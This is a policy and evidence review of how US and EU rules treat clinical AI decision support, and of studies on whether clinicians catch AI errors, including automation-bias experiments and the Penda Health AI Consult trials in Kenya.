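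As a wellness companion, the product could promote exercise as one of several healthy habits that "may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure". FDA lists a similar claim among its examples of permitted wellness claims. The vendor would not have to submit evidence to FDA before launch. If the companion displayed blood pressure from a wristband, the vendor would need to validate the readings, but its own testing could be enough. FDA states that coverage by this policy doesn't show that a product is safe or effective. If the breathless man typed in his symptoms and the companion replied that he probably had heart failure, it would have gone beyond its wellness purpose.

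The same model could support physicians by ranking possible causes of breathlessness and showing the guideline passages and patient details behind each. Its label would limit it to non-urgent appointments. The vendor would judge for itself whether the model met the four criteria and would not have to submit anything to FDA. The vendor should have validation results to describe to the physician, but FDA sets no minimum accuracy and does not check the results beforehand.

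If the model were sold as a diagnostic device, the vendor could claim that it detects heart failure in adults with breathlessness. The vendor would then have to apply to the FDA. It would probably need to test the model on patients whose diagnosis doctors had established by other means, and show how many cases the model found and how many healthy people it flagged. After launch, the vendor would have to report malfunctions and serious injuries.

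| Sold as | Typical claim | Evidence FDA examines before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Wellness companion | Encourages habits that may reduce the risk of high blood pressure | None |
| Support for physicians | Ranks possible causes for a physician to review | None, if the product meets all four criteria |
| Diagnostic device | Detects heart failure in adults with breathlessness | Performance for the claimed use and patients |

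If the vendor let the model read ultrasound images, the version for physicians would become a medical device even if the wording on its label stayed the same.

Stronger claims require more evidence. This makes some sense, because a patient has more reason to rely on "detects heart failure" than on advice about exercise. But the requirement does not account for how well the user can catch a mistake. Wellness companions face the least scrutiny, even though their users may have no medical training and no clinician to ask.

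### Europe regulates the advice and the oversight

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions generally belongs to class IIa or higher. Devices in those classes need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to check them. Software therefore comes under regulation in the EU because it informs a clinician's decision, whereas in the United States it can fall outside regulation if the clinician can review the basis for its advice.

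FDA lists drug-interaction alerts among its examples of exempt decision support, whereas the EU's Court of Justice held in *Snitem* (2017) that prescribing software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. The vendor's wording matters in Europe too, since the Regulation defines a product's intended purpose partly by its label, instructions and promotional material.

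The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties about human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. That covers most AI for diagnosis and treatment. An AI scribe that only writes notes is usually not a medical device, so these duties would not apply to it on this basis.

Article 14 applies to the vendor, which the Act calls the provider. The vendor must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The vendor must also enable them to remain aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too much, which Article 14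 calls automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, and Article 14 does not require vendors to show that users catch errors.

Under Article 26, a hospital that deploys a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it seems dangerous, report serious incidents and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. These requirements cover much of what a reviewer needs, but the article doesn't mention time. A regulator could read "support" as including time, though a hospital short of staff may not.

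To avoid two separate procedures, the notified body checks compliance with the AI Act as part of the medical device assessment.

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act do not yet apply to AI medical devices. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that the articles would apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, and from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage and the pricing of health insurance. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so a hospital could keep using an older tool for years without these duties applying.

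The duties may also change before they apply. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, where most of the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly. The Commission could bring some of them back through rules under medical device law. The Commission argues that manufacturers already undergo a demanding assessment and should not face overlapping ones.

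### Rules that name the human's task

Device law mostly governs what vendors build. Some US rules on payment, insurance and professional practice instead state what a person must do.

The most detailed recent example comes from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Medicare pays for a yearly appointment that includes a personalised prevention plan, as CMS's *Annual Wellness Visit* sets out. On 25 November 2026 CMS updated its guidance to say what AI may do there. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, summarises the answer. AI may:

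- give the patient the health risk assessment;
- pull medical and family histories from the record;
- reconcile lists of medicines;
- give a depression screen;
- draft the prevention plan.

The clinician must review each of these and still conduct the visit. CMS doesn't currently accept AI for the cognitive assessment or for routine measurements such as weight and blood pressure.

This is more precise than telling a clinician to "exercise judgement", because she knows which outputs she must check. Some are easier to check than others. She can go through a list of medicines with the patient and find the one he stopped taking, but with the depression screen she sees a score and may not have seen the patient hesitate before answering. Excluding the cognitive assessment is consistent with that concern, since Medicare's regulations define that assessment partly as direct observation of the patient.

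State legislatures have concentrated on insurers. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that care is not medically necessary, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An insurer that uses AI must also ensure that the tool doesn't rely solely on data about groups of patients, and must let the state inspect it.

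Other states divide the work between people and software differently. Texas's SB 815 bars companies that review the need for care from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly", although they may use one for administrative support. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Arizona's law comes closest to prohibiting nominal oversight, but a signature alone would not show an inspector whether the director had exercised independent judgement or merely agreed with a recommendation.

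None of these three laws stops an insurer from letting software approve care automatically. Treating approvals and denials differently makes sense for patients, because a wrong denial can leave them untreated. But state insurance law generally doesn't apply to plans in which employers pay for their workers' care themselves, and most Americans with insurance through an employer are in such plans.

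A few laws cover treatment itself. Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy or communicating therapeutically with clients. A licensed professional must review and approve any AI-generated treatment plan, and each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000. In Texas, SB 1188 lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates. Utah, by contrast, has tested software that renews some prescriptions by itself.

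### Why regulators want lighter rules

Gonzalez and Newberger report that Marty Makary, FDA's commissioner at the time, said the January guidance was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, also objected on legal grounds. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), they argued that FDA had held back useful software by adding conditions with little basis in the statute. If they were right, FDA was regulating products that Congress had told it not to regulate.

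Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise companies on FDA rules, also raise the issue of fairness. Large technology firms had sold unregulated heart-rate monitors for years, while smaller, more cautious companies asked FDA about similar products and learned that theirs were medical devices.

CMS published a roadmap for clinical AI in November 2026. Bettelheim (2026), in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*, reports that the agency wants a "better than today" standard for safety and effectiveness. CMS acknowledges AI's false outputs, bias and security weaknesses, but wants to weigh them against the delayed access, uneven quality and avoidable errors of present care. It would begin with lower-risk uses, allow more autonomy where evidence supports it, and seek national standards so that developers don't face different rules in different states. Such standards could weaken laws like California's.

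Comparing a tool with present care is reasonable, because a patient who waits four months for a cardiologist is also at risk, and a rule that keeps a good tool off the market does not help him. But a "better than today" standard requires someone to measure both today's care and the tool's results. Landi (2026), in *At CTA event, federal health officials outline AI ambitions*, found in September that questions about evidence, safety and appropriate human oversight remained open even as CMS made clinical AI a leading priority.

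### The assumption that clinicians can review

The US exemption for decision support depends on a clinician doing some of the checking that FDA would otherwise do, but the legal test concerns what the vendor intends her to be able to do. FDA says that developers may need usability testing "in some cases", but it does not generally require them to show that clinicians review the advice or reject it when it is wrong. In each of its examples of exempt software, FDA assumes that clinicians are able to review the advice, saying that the intended professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the evidence. An LLM vendor can write the same expectation on a label without knowing how much time the doctor has for each patient.

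A defender of the exemption could say that a doctor needn't understand how an LLM works to check its advice. If the tool recommends a drug and links to a guideline, she can open the guideline and see whether it recommends that drug for a patient like hers. This is a real review of the recommendation's basis, and a better one than a colleague's passing remark would allow. The check is less useful for catching omissions, because one guideline won't reveal a newer trial that the software failed to find. It also doesn't show that the answer came from the cited source, since an LLM can attach a plausible reference to a conclusion it reached some other way.

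Gonzalez and Newberger think FDA's past approach to low-risk software was too conservative, but they ask whether the agency has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses from tools that nobody has properly validated. A clinician who sees one patient at a time would struggle to notice that problem. Nicholson Price's complaint that regulation already relies too heavily on individual clinicians is stronger now that FDA lets more software through based on their review.

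The exemption also reduces what regulators can learn afterwards, because vendors of exempt software have no duty under the device rules to report malfunctions to FDA. If clinicians routinely miss a tool's errors, FDA, which relied on their review, may learn of the problem only after most others have.

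## Do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

The US exemption for decision support assumes that a clinician with enough time and training can spot bad advice. Researchers have tested whether clinicians do, mostly by showing them wrong advice about written cases or stored images and recording what they decide. Clinicians in these experiments missed many of the errors, even when they were experienced or had trained for the task. Yet several trials found that clinicians were right more often with AI than without it, which can be true even of clinicians who miss many of its errors.

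### Trained physicians and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases, with ChatGPT's recommendations available alongside the usual references. Half could see GPT-4o's original recommendations, while the other half could see a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician. NEJM AI published the trial in 2026.

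Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in, judging the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

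These averages understate the effect of wrong recommendations, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If its physicians did as well as the others on those three cases, they got about 62% of the cases with planted errors right, for a rough correction rate of 0.62. This estimate is generous because physicians who didn't consult ChatGPT had no error to correct.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial had no untrained group. The trial shows that 20 hours of training didn't prevent the problem, but the training may have reduced it. Both groups also used ChatGPT, so the trial can't establish whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

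### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

An earlier radiology experiment found much lower correction rates. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

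Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the inexperienced chose the right category in 19.8% of cases, the moderately experienced in 24.8% and the very experienced in 45.5%. The very experienced caught errors more than twice as often as the inexperienced, but still missed over half.

The readings had no consequences for any patient, and a wrong category isn't always a missed cancer. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The higher rate inflates the total number of mistakes but doesn't obviously inflate the share that radiologists miss, since someone who sees a wrong suggestion every few minutes has more reason to be suspicious than someone who sees one a week.

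Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice but attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy to a similar extent in both cases.

AI can also mislead a reader by flagging nothing. In a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, ten readers from the UK's breast screening service read 60 mammograms with and without AI while researchers tracked their eyes. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the test set included 14 false negatives and 14 false positives from the AI. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked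 at these images less closely when they had the AI. The study is small, but it compares the same readers on the same cancers, so difficult images are unlikely to explain the drop. A rule that readers must check every flag would not have helped, because the AI did not flag these cancers.

### When the clinician and the AI are both wrong

A clinician who disagrees with the software has a reason to look again, but she has no such reason when both make the same mistake. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, call this false confirmation and consider it exceedingly difficult to detect.

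The best public figures come from a study of skin lesions. A total of 109 physicians judged whether images showed melanoma or a harmless mole, first alone and later with advice and explanations from an AI. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in their *Reply to* a critique by Rosenbacke and two co-authors, published the counts for every combination of right and wrong:

| | Physician right at first | Physician wrong at first |
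|---|---|---|
| AI right | 853 cases, 795 still right after the advice | 359 cases, 199 right after the advice |
| AI wrong | 146 cases, 82 still right after the advice | 150 cases, 19 right after the advice |

The physicians' final answers were right in 994 of the 1,212 cases where the AI was right, an acceptance rate of 0.82. They were right in 101 of the 296 cases where it was wrong, a correction rate of 0.34. Alone, they had been right in 146 of those 296 cases (49%), so they would have missed about half of the AI's errors even if it had not influenced them. Its advice reduced the share they got right from 49% to 34%.

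In the melanoma study, ignoring good advice did more harm than following bad advice. Physicians kept a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice from the AI 160 times, and abandoned a correct one for incorrect advice 64 times. They were right in 66% of cases alone and 73% with the AI, while the AI alone was right in 80%. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) also found that ignoring good advice did more harm, in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*.

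In 131 of the 150 cases where the physician and the AI were both wrong at first, the physician kept the wrong diagnosis. The physicians had made these errors before seeing the AI's advice, so the AI didn't cause them. But a matching diagnosis from the AI could do harm by discouraging further checks. A doctor who was unsure about a mole might have asked a colleague or taken a biopsy, and may not bother once the software gives the same diagnosis.

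It isn't clear how common false confirmation is in practice, because nobody has measured its rate in routine care. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, Rosenbacke (2025) had 11 physicians make 330 diagnoses of recurrent ear infections in children, and false confirmation made up more than two-thirds of all errors. In the melanoma data, it accounts for 131 of the 413 errors that remained after the advice, just under a third. Rosenbacke and colleagues say, based on simulations, that false confirmation could reduce diagnostic accuracy to between 5% and 30%, but Omeljančiuk and colleagues describe this as an empirical finding that it occurs in 5% to 30% of clinical decisions.

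### Trials in which AI improved diagnosis

PulmoFoundation is an AI model that reads microscope slides of lung tissue. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, tested it with eight pathologists, four senior and four junior. Each pathologist diagnosed 658 cases twice, once with the model and once without, at least four weeks apart. The cases covered four tasks, including deciding during an operation whether tissue was cancerous and working out where a tumour that had spread to the lung had started.

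The pathologists were right in 83.2% of cases without the model and 91.7% with it. Their median time per case fell by 18.3% when they used it. Agreement between them rose from 0.55 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Because accuracy rose too, at least part of the increase in agreement came from more of them being right, rather than from more of them copying the same mistakes.

This is good evidence that the model helps pathologists with these tasks, since the errors were the model's own and occurred at their natural rate. But the team that built the model also ran the trial, which included only eight pathologists. Overall accuracy also includes cases where the model was right, so a large gain doesn't prove that pathologists are good at catching its errors.

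*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment that was closer to an ordinary appointment. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, played by an LLM working from scripts. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, a copilot listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation, and these included the right one in an estimated 74.6% of consultations with the copilot and 62.3% without it. The right diagnosis came first in 57% of consultations with the copilot and 47.8% without it, but that difference could be due to chance.

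The copilot's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the assisted consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of them (57%). Some doctors would have made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion. The researchers could estimate how many because the copilot also ran during the unassisted consultations, with its suggestions hidden from the doctors. It was wrong in 47 of those, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 19 (40%). The adjusted difference of 17 percentage points suggests that doctors relied too much on the copilot, but the confidence interval runs from −3 to 37, so the difference could also be due to chance.

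When the copilot's suggestion was correct, doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 73 of 89 consultations (82%) where they could see it and in 47 of 73 (64%) where they couldn't. Seeing a suggestion therefore raised agreement by about 17 points whether it was right or wrong. There is little sign that the doctors could tell good suggestions from bad ones, so they seem to have benefited mainly because the copilot was right more often than not. By subtraction, they put the right diagnosis first in 6 of the 51 consultations where they saw a wrong suggestion, compared with 14 of the 47 where it was hidden.

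The benefit is probably smaller in routine care than it was in the trial. The researchers chose difficult cases, and the doctors had no access to guidelines, search engines or colleagues. In the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did about 8 points worse with the copilot, though the researchers treat that result as exploratory. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, the copilot's vendor.

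### Do explanations help?

Clinicians might find it easier to reject wrong advice if they could see the reasons for it, and FDA's criterion on independent review rests on a similar idea. Early evidence was discouraging. Jabbour and colleagues tested such explanations in a randomised vignette survey about hospital patients, published in JAMA in 2023. Cusacovich and colleagues cite the survey among the evidence that explanations alone don't reliably prevent overreliance.

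LLMs can give fuller explanations than older tools. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists were asked to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a scan and a short description. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in place.

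Radiologists who saw an LLM's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. The other two formats did not clearly improve accuracy over working alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the LLM's errors.

Their figures on wrong advice don't support that conclusion. Radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, and in 25.0% to 30.6% of cases with a bare diagnosis. Some of the gain may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong across formats, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.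 But that analysis left out some of the most informative cases, and another that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning. So the format may help, perhaps by making radiologists more likely to accept correct advice.

Radiologists did worst with the ranked list when the AI's advice was wrong. If the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. The FDA considers a list of options less likely to replace a professional's judgement than a single answer. In this experiment the list didn't make radiologists more critical, but the comparison is rough because GPT-4 didn't make the same errors in every format.

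Images may help clinicians catch the AI's mistakes better than text does. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI suggestions, then with suggestions plus heatmaps of the areas that influenced the AI. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the AI's rating came first, radiologists followed the altered ratings in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them.

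A heatmap shows the radiologist where to look, and if the highlighted area is normal tissue, she has a reason to doubt the rating. But the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice when they used the heatmaps, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In the melanoma study, explanations made little difference. Physicians who had been wrong at first rejected correct advice in 170 of 359 cases without explanations and 160 with them.

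Explanations can also make bad advice more convincing. Sánchez notes that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, and different methods can give contradictory explanations for the same output. In Rosenbacke's interviews, physicians trusted AI considerably more when it came with explanations. This added trust is useful only if physicians trust correct advice more than incorrect advice.

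### Why the results differ

The experiments' results look more consistent when the cases where the AI gave wrong advice are separated from the rest. For those cases, the last column gives clinicians' accuracy without the AI's advice.

| Experiment | Right when AI was right | Right when AI was wrong | Right on AI errors without seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 91% | about 62% (estimate) | – |
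| Dratsch and colleagues, least experienced | 80% | 20% | – |
| Dratsch and colleagues, most experienced | 82% | 46% | – |
| Melanoma study | 82% | 34% | 49% |
| UK screening readers, missed cancers | – | 39% | 71% |
| Copilot simulation, first diagnosis | 82% | 12% | 30% |

Differences in how often the AI is wrong explain much of the apparent conflict. Suppose a reader has an acceptance rate of 0.80 and a correction rate of 0.20, close to those of the least experienced radiologists. By the formula for team accuracy, she would be right in 62% of cases with an AI that is right 70% of the time, and in 77% with one that is right 95% of the time, even though her ability to catch errors would be the same. A trial of an accurate tool can therefore report a large gain even if its users catch few of the errors.

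A high error rate might also make clinicians more cautious, but even a warning may not be enough for them to catch the AI's mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice after being told the system was unreliable.

Planted errors can be easier to catch than natural ones. An AI tends to fail on hard cases, which clinicians often get wrong too. In the melanoma study, physicians working alone were right in 70% of the cases the AI got right and 49% of those it got wrong. A researcher can plant an error in an easy case, where a competent doctor has a good chance of spotting it. This may be one reason Qazi's physicians did better than the doctors in the copilot simulation. It can't be the only reason, because Dratsch's errors were also planted and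 the radiologists missed most of them.

Some outputs are also easier to check than others. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to a specific spot the clinician can inspect quickly, as in colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen. Checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The idea fits the heatmap results and could explain why a bare BI-RADS category misled so many radiologists. The PulmoFoundation results fit less well, because pathologists improved even though the tasks required classifying the whole case. Sánchez presents the idea as a hypothesis, and none of these trials tested it directly.

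Expertise helps clinicians reject bad advice, but experts also have less to gain from good advice. In the melanoma study, the 15 best physicians made 26 errors in 205 cases alone and 38 with the AI, while the 20 weakest made 145 errors in 272 cases alone and 99 with it. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers ranked physicians by the same unaided answers they used as the baseline, and some of the best had probably been lucky. In the copilot simulation, doctors who did worst on their own also gained the most, but that result has the same weakness. If the pattern is real, the clinicians who benefit most from AI are also the least able to notice when it is wrong.

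### What vignettes leave out

A vignette gives the doctor only the facts that someone else chose as relevant. She can't notice a swollen calf unless the author mentioned it. In a real consultation, observations like this may be her best evidence that the software is wrong, so vignettes could understate how many errors she would catch. Later test results, a colleague or a return visit can also expose a mistake before it does serious harm, but none of these experiments followed patients that far.

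Other features of the experiments probably helped clinicians catch more errors than they would in practice. The physicians in Qazi's experiment had more than 12 minutes per case and knew they were in a study. A doctor in a busy clinic may have far less time and may see hundreds of good answers before the first serious error. The experiments also ended within hours or weeks, too soon to show whether clinicians get better at spotting a tool's typical failures or gradually stop looking for them.

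Vignettes may also fail to predict what happens in live care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in working clinics. Physicians who received an LLM's assessment before seeing the patient wrote notes that the researchers couldn't reliably tell apart from other physicians' notes. If the physicians had copied the assessment, their notes would probably have looked different, but similar notes don't show that they caught any errors.

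There is hardly any direct evidence on whether the doctor with the portable ultrasound machine would catch the AI's mistakes. The review for sonographers found no experiment that exposed them to deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning. Scanning differs from reading a stored mammogram because the operator decides where to point the probe. She can take another view if she doubts the software, but if she stops scanning once it displays "heart failure", she may never capture the image that would have contradicted it.

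## What happens to oversight in routine care and insurance review?

Some of the most detailed evidence on how clinicians use AI advice in ordinary appointments comes from Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients see a clinical officer with about four years of training, who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. Penda's software, AI Consult, comments on the clinical officer's decisions but cannot make them. In one large study, clinicians who had the software made fewer errors than those who didn't. In another, patients did about equally well whether or not their clinician had it.

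### How AI Consult works

AI Consult runs inside the electronic record. Each time the clinician finishes a main field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves to the next, the software sends the record, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI. Penda's instructions to the model include a summary of relevant guidelines and examples of what should count as serious. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before she continues, but she can leave her entry unchanged.

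Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have missed it on any other day. She also says the tool's advice is helpful only about half the time, though seldom wrong.

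Here the clinician commits to her own diagnosis before the software reviews it, so she forms her judgement independently. With most decision support, the clinician instead approves what the software proposes. If the software misses her mistake, the patient usually gets the care he would have had without the software.

Penda reached this design after several attempts. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. An earlier version ran only when the clinician pressed a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, but that clinicians tended to skip it when a case looked familiar. An optional check like this could miss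 errors that clinicians don't suspect they are making.

### Fewer errors, similar outcomes

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the automatic version after Penda had given it to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The study team came from Penda and OpenAI. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial at the same company, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days.

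| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 106 | 103 |
| Patient visits | 39,849 | 9,691 |
| Main measure | Errors in the record, as rated by physicians | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result with AI | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | 2.2% failed, against 2.0% without AI |
| Median time with the clinician | 16.4 minutes, against 13.0 without AI | 11 minutes in both groups |
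| OpenAI's part | Funded the study and helped analyse and report it | Gave Penda computing credits and technical advice, but had no part in the study |

The error reductions in the 2025 study are relative. Its other figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error, so these rates depend heavily on who is judging.

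In the trial, treatment failure included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is consistent with a modest benefit or none. Michigan Public's reported "23% decrease in treatment failures" is the adjusted figure, not a difference in the raw rates.

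### What clinicians did with the alerts

In the first month of the 2025 study, showing clinicians the alerts made almost no difference. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with at least one red alert unresolved. The software also ran silently on visits by clinicians without the tool, so Penda could calculate their rate too. Both groups began at 35–40%.

Penda then coached the clinicians. Colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool, and managers sent each clinician their left-in-red rate and rank among peers. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the month before the coaching to 13% afterwards.

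A left-in-red rate counts every unresolved alert against the clinician, even if the alert was wrong. The physician panel found a treatment error in 68% of visits where clinicians had left a treatment alert in red, so the clinician may have been right in about a third of these visits. Penda had reviewed its red alerts and found them generally good, so it was reasonable to encourage clinicians to follow them. But if an update to the model made the alerts worse, the same coaching would push clinicians to follow worse advice. Clinicians may also stop looking for errors when they see a green tick, though the panel found a treatment error in 34% of visits that ended in green.

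In the 2026 trial, six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 284 cases. Even if all 232 decisions to ignore the advice were unjustified, clinicians had followed it fully or in part in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified cases. Few of the alerts were bad, so the reviewers were probably objecting mostly to clinicians who followed good advice only in part.

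A study of the older, button-operated version suggests that clinicians were also poor at telling good advice from bad. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visits. The LLM gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and that advice appeared in the final record of 67 (58%). By the researchers' count, clinicians acted on 22% of the beneficial advice.

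Part of that contrast may come from how much work it took to follow each kind of advice. The researchers re-examined the cases with major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as the LLM endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already entered. A clinician "follows" an endorsement by doing nothing, but has to change her plan to follow a correction. Many of these cases are better described as false confirmation, in which the clinician and the software make the same mistake. The study had no comparison group, and follow-up found no patients injured by the advice.

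### Why better decisions may not show in outcomes

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, because many common conditions resolve by themselves. Even much better clinical reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's investigators, explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. With failure rates near 2%, the trial was large enough to detect a halving of the rate, but not a much smaller reduction. His colleague Bilal Mateen told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

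Fourteen days is also too short to show some benefits. A clinician who notices high blood pressure may prevent a stroke ten years later. Some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from AI Consult, because Penda's clinicians had been able to use the older version since February 2024.

Patients' reports can even make worse care look better. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines then sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Some patients were probably satisfied because they got an antibiotic they wanted but didn't need.

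A less favourable explanation is that the notes improved more than the care. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and the reviewers in both studies judged the visits from those notes. In the trial, clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use, new diagnoses of hypertension or referrals for malnourished children, though some of these comparisons were small. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the LLM cost.

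*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility more directly at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a plan, saw an LLM's feedback and could revise the plan. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans, but physicians who examined the same patients on site saw little or no improvement. A study that relies on records can therefore overstate how much a tool helps, and this may have inflated Penda's figures of 13% and 16%.

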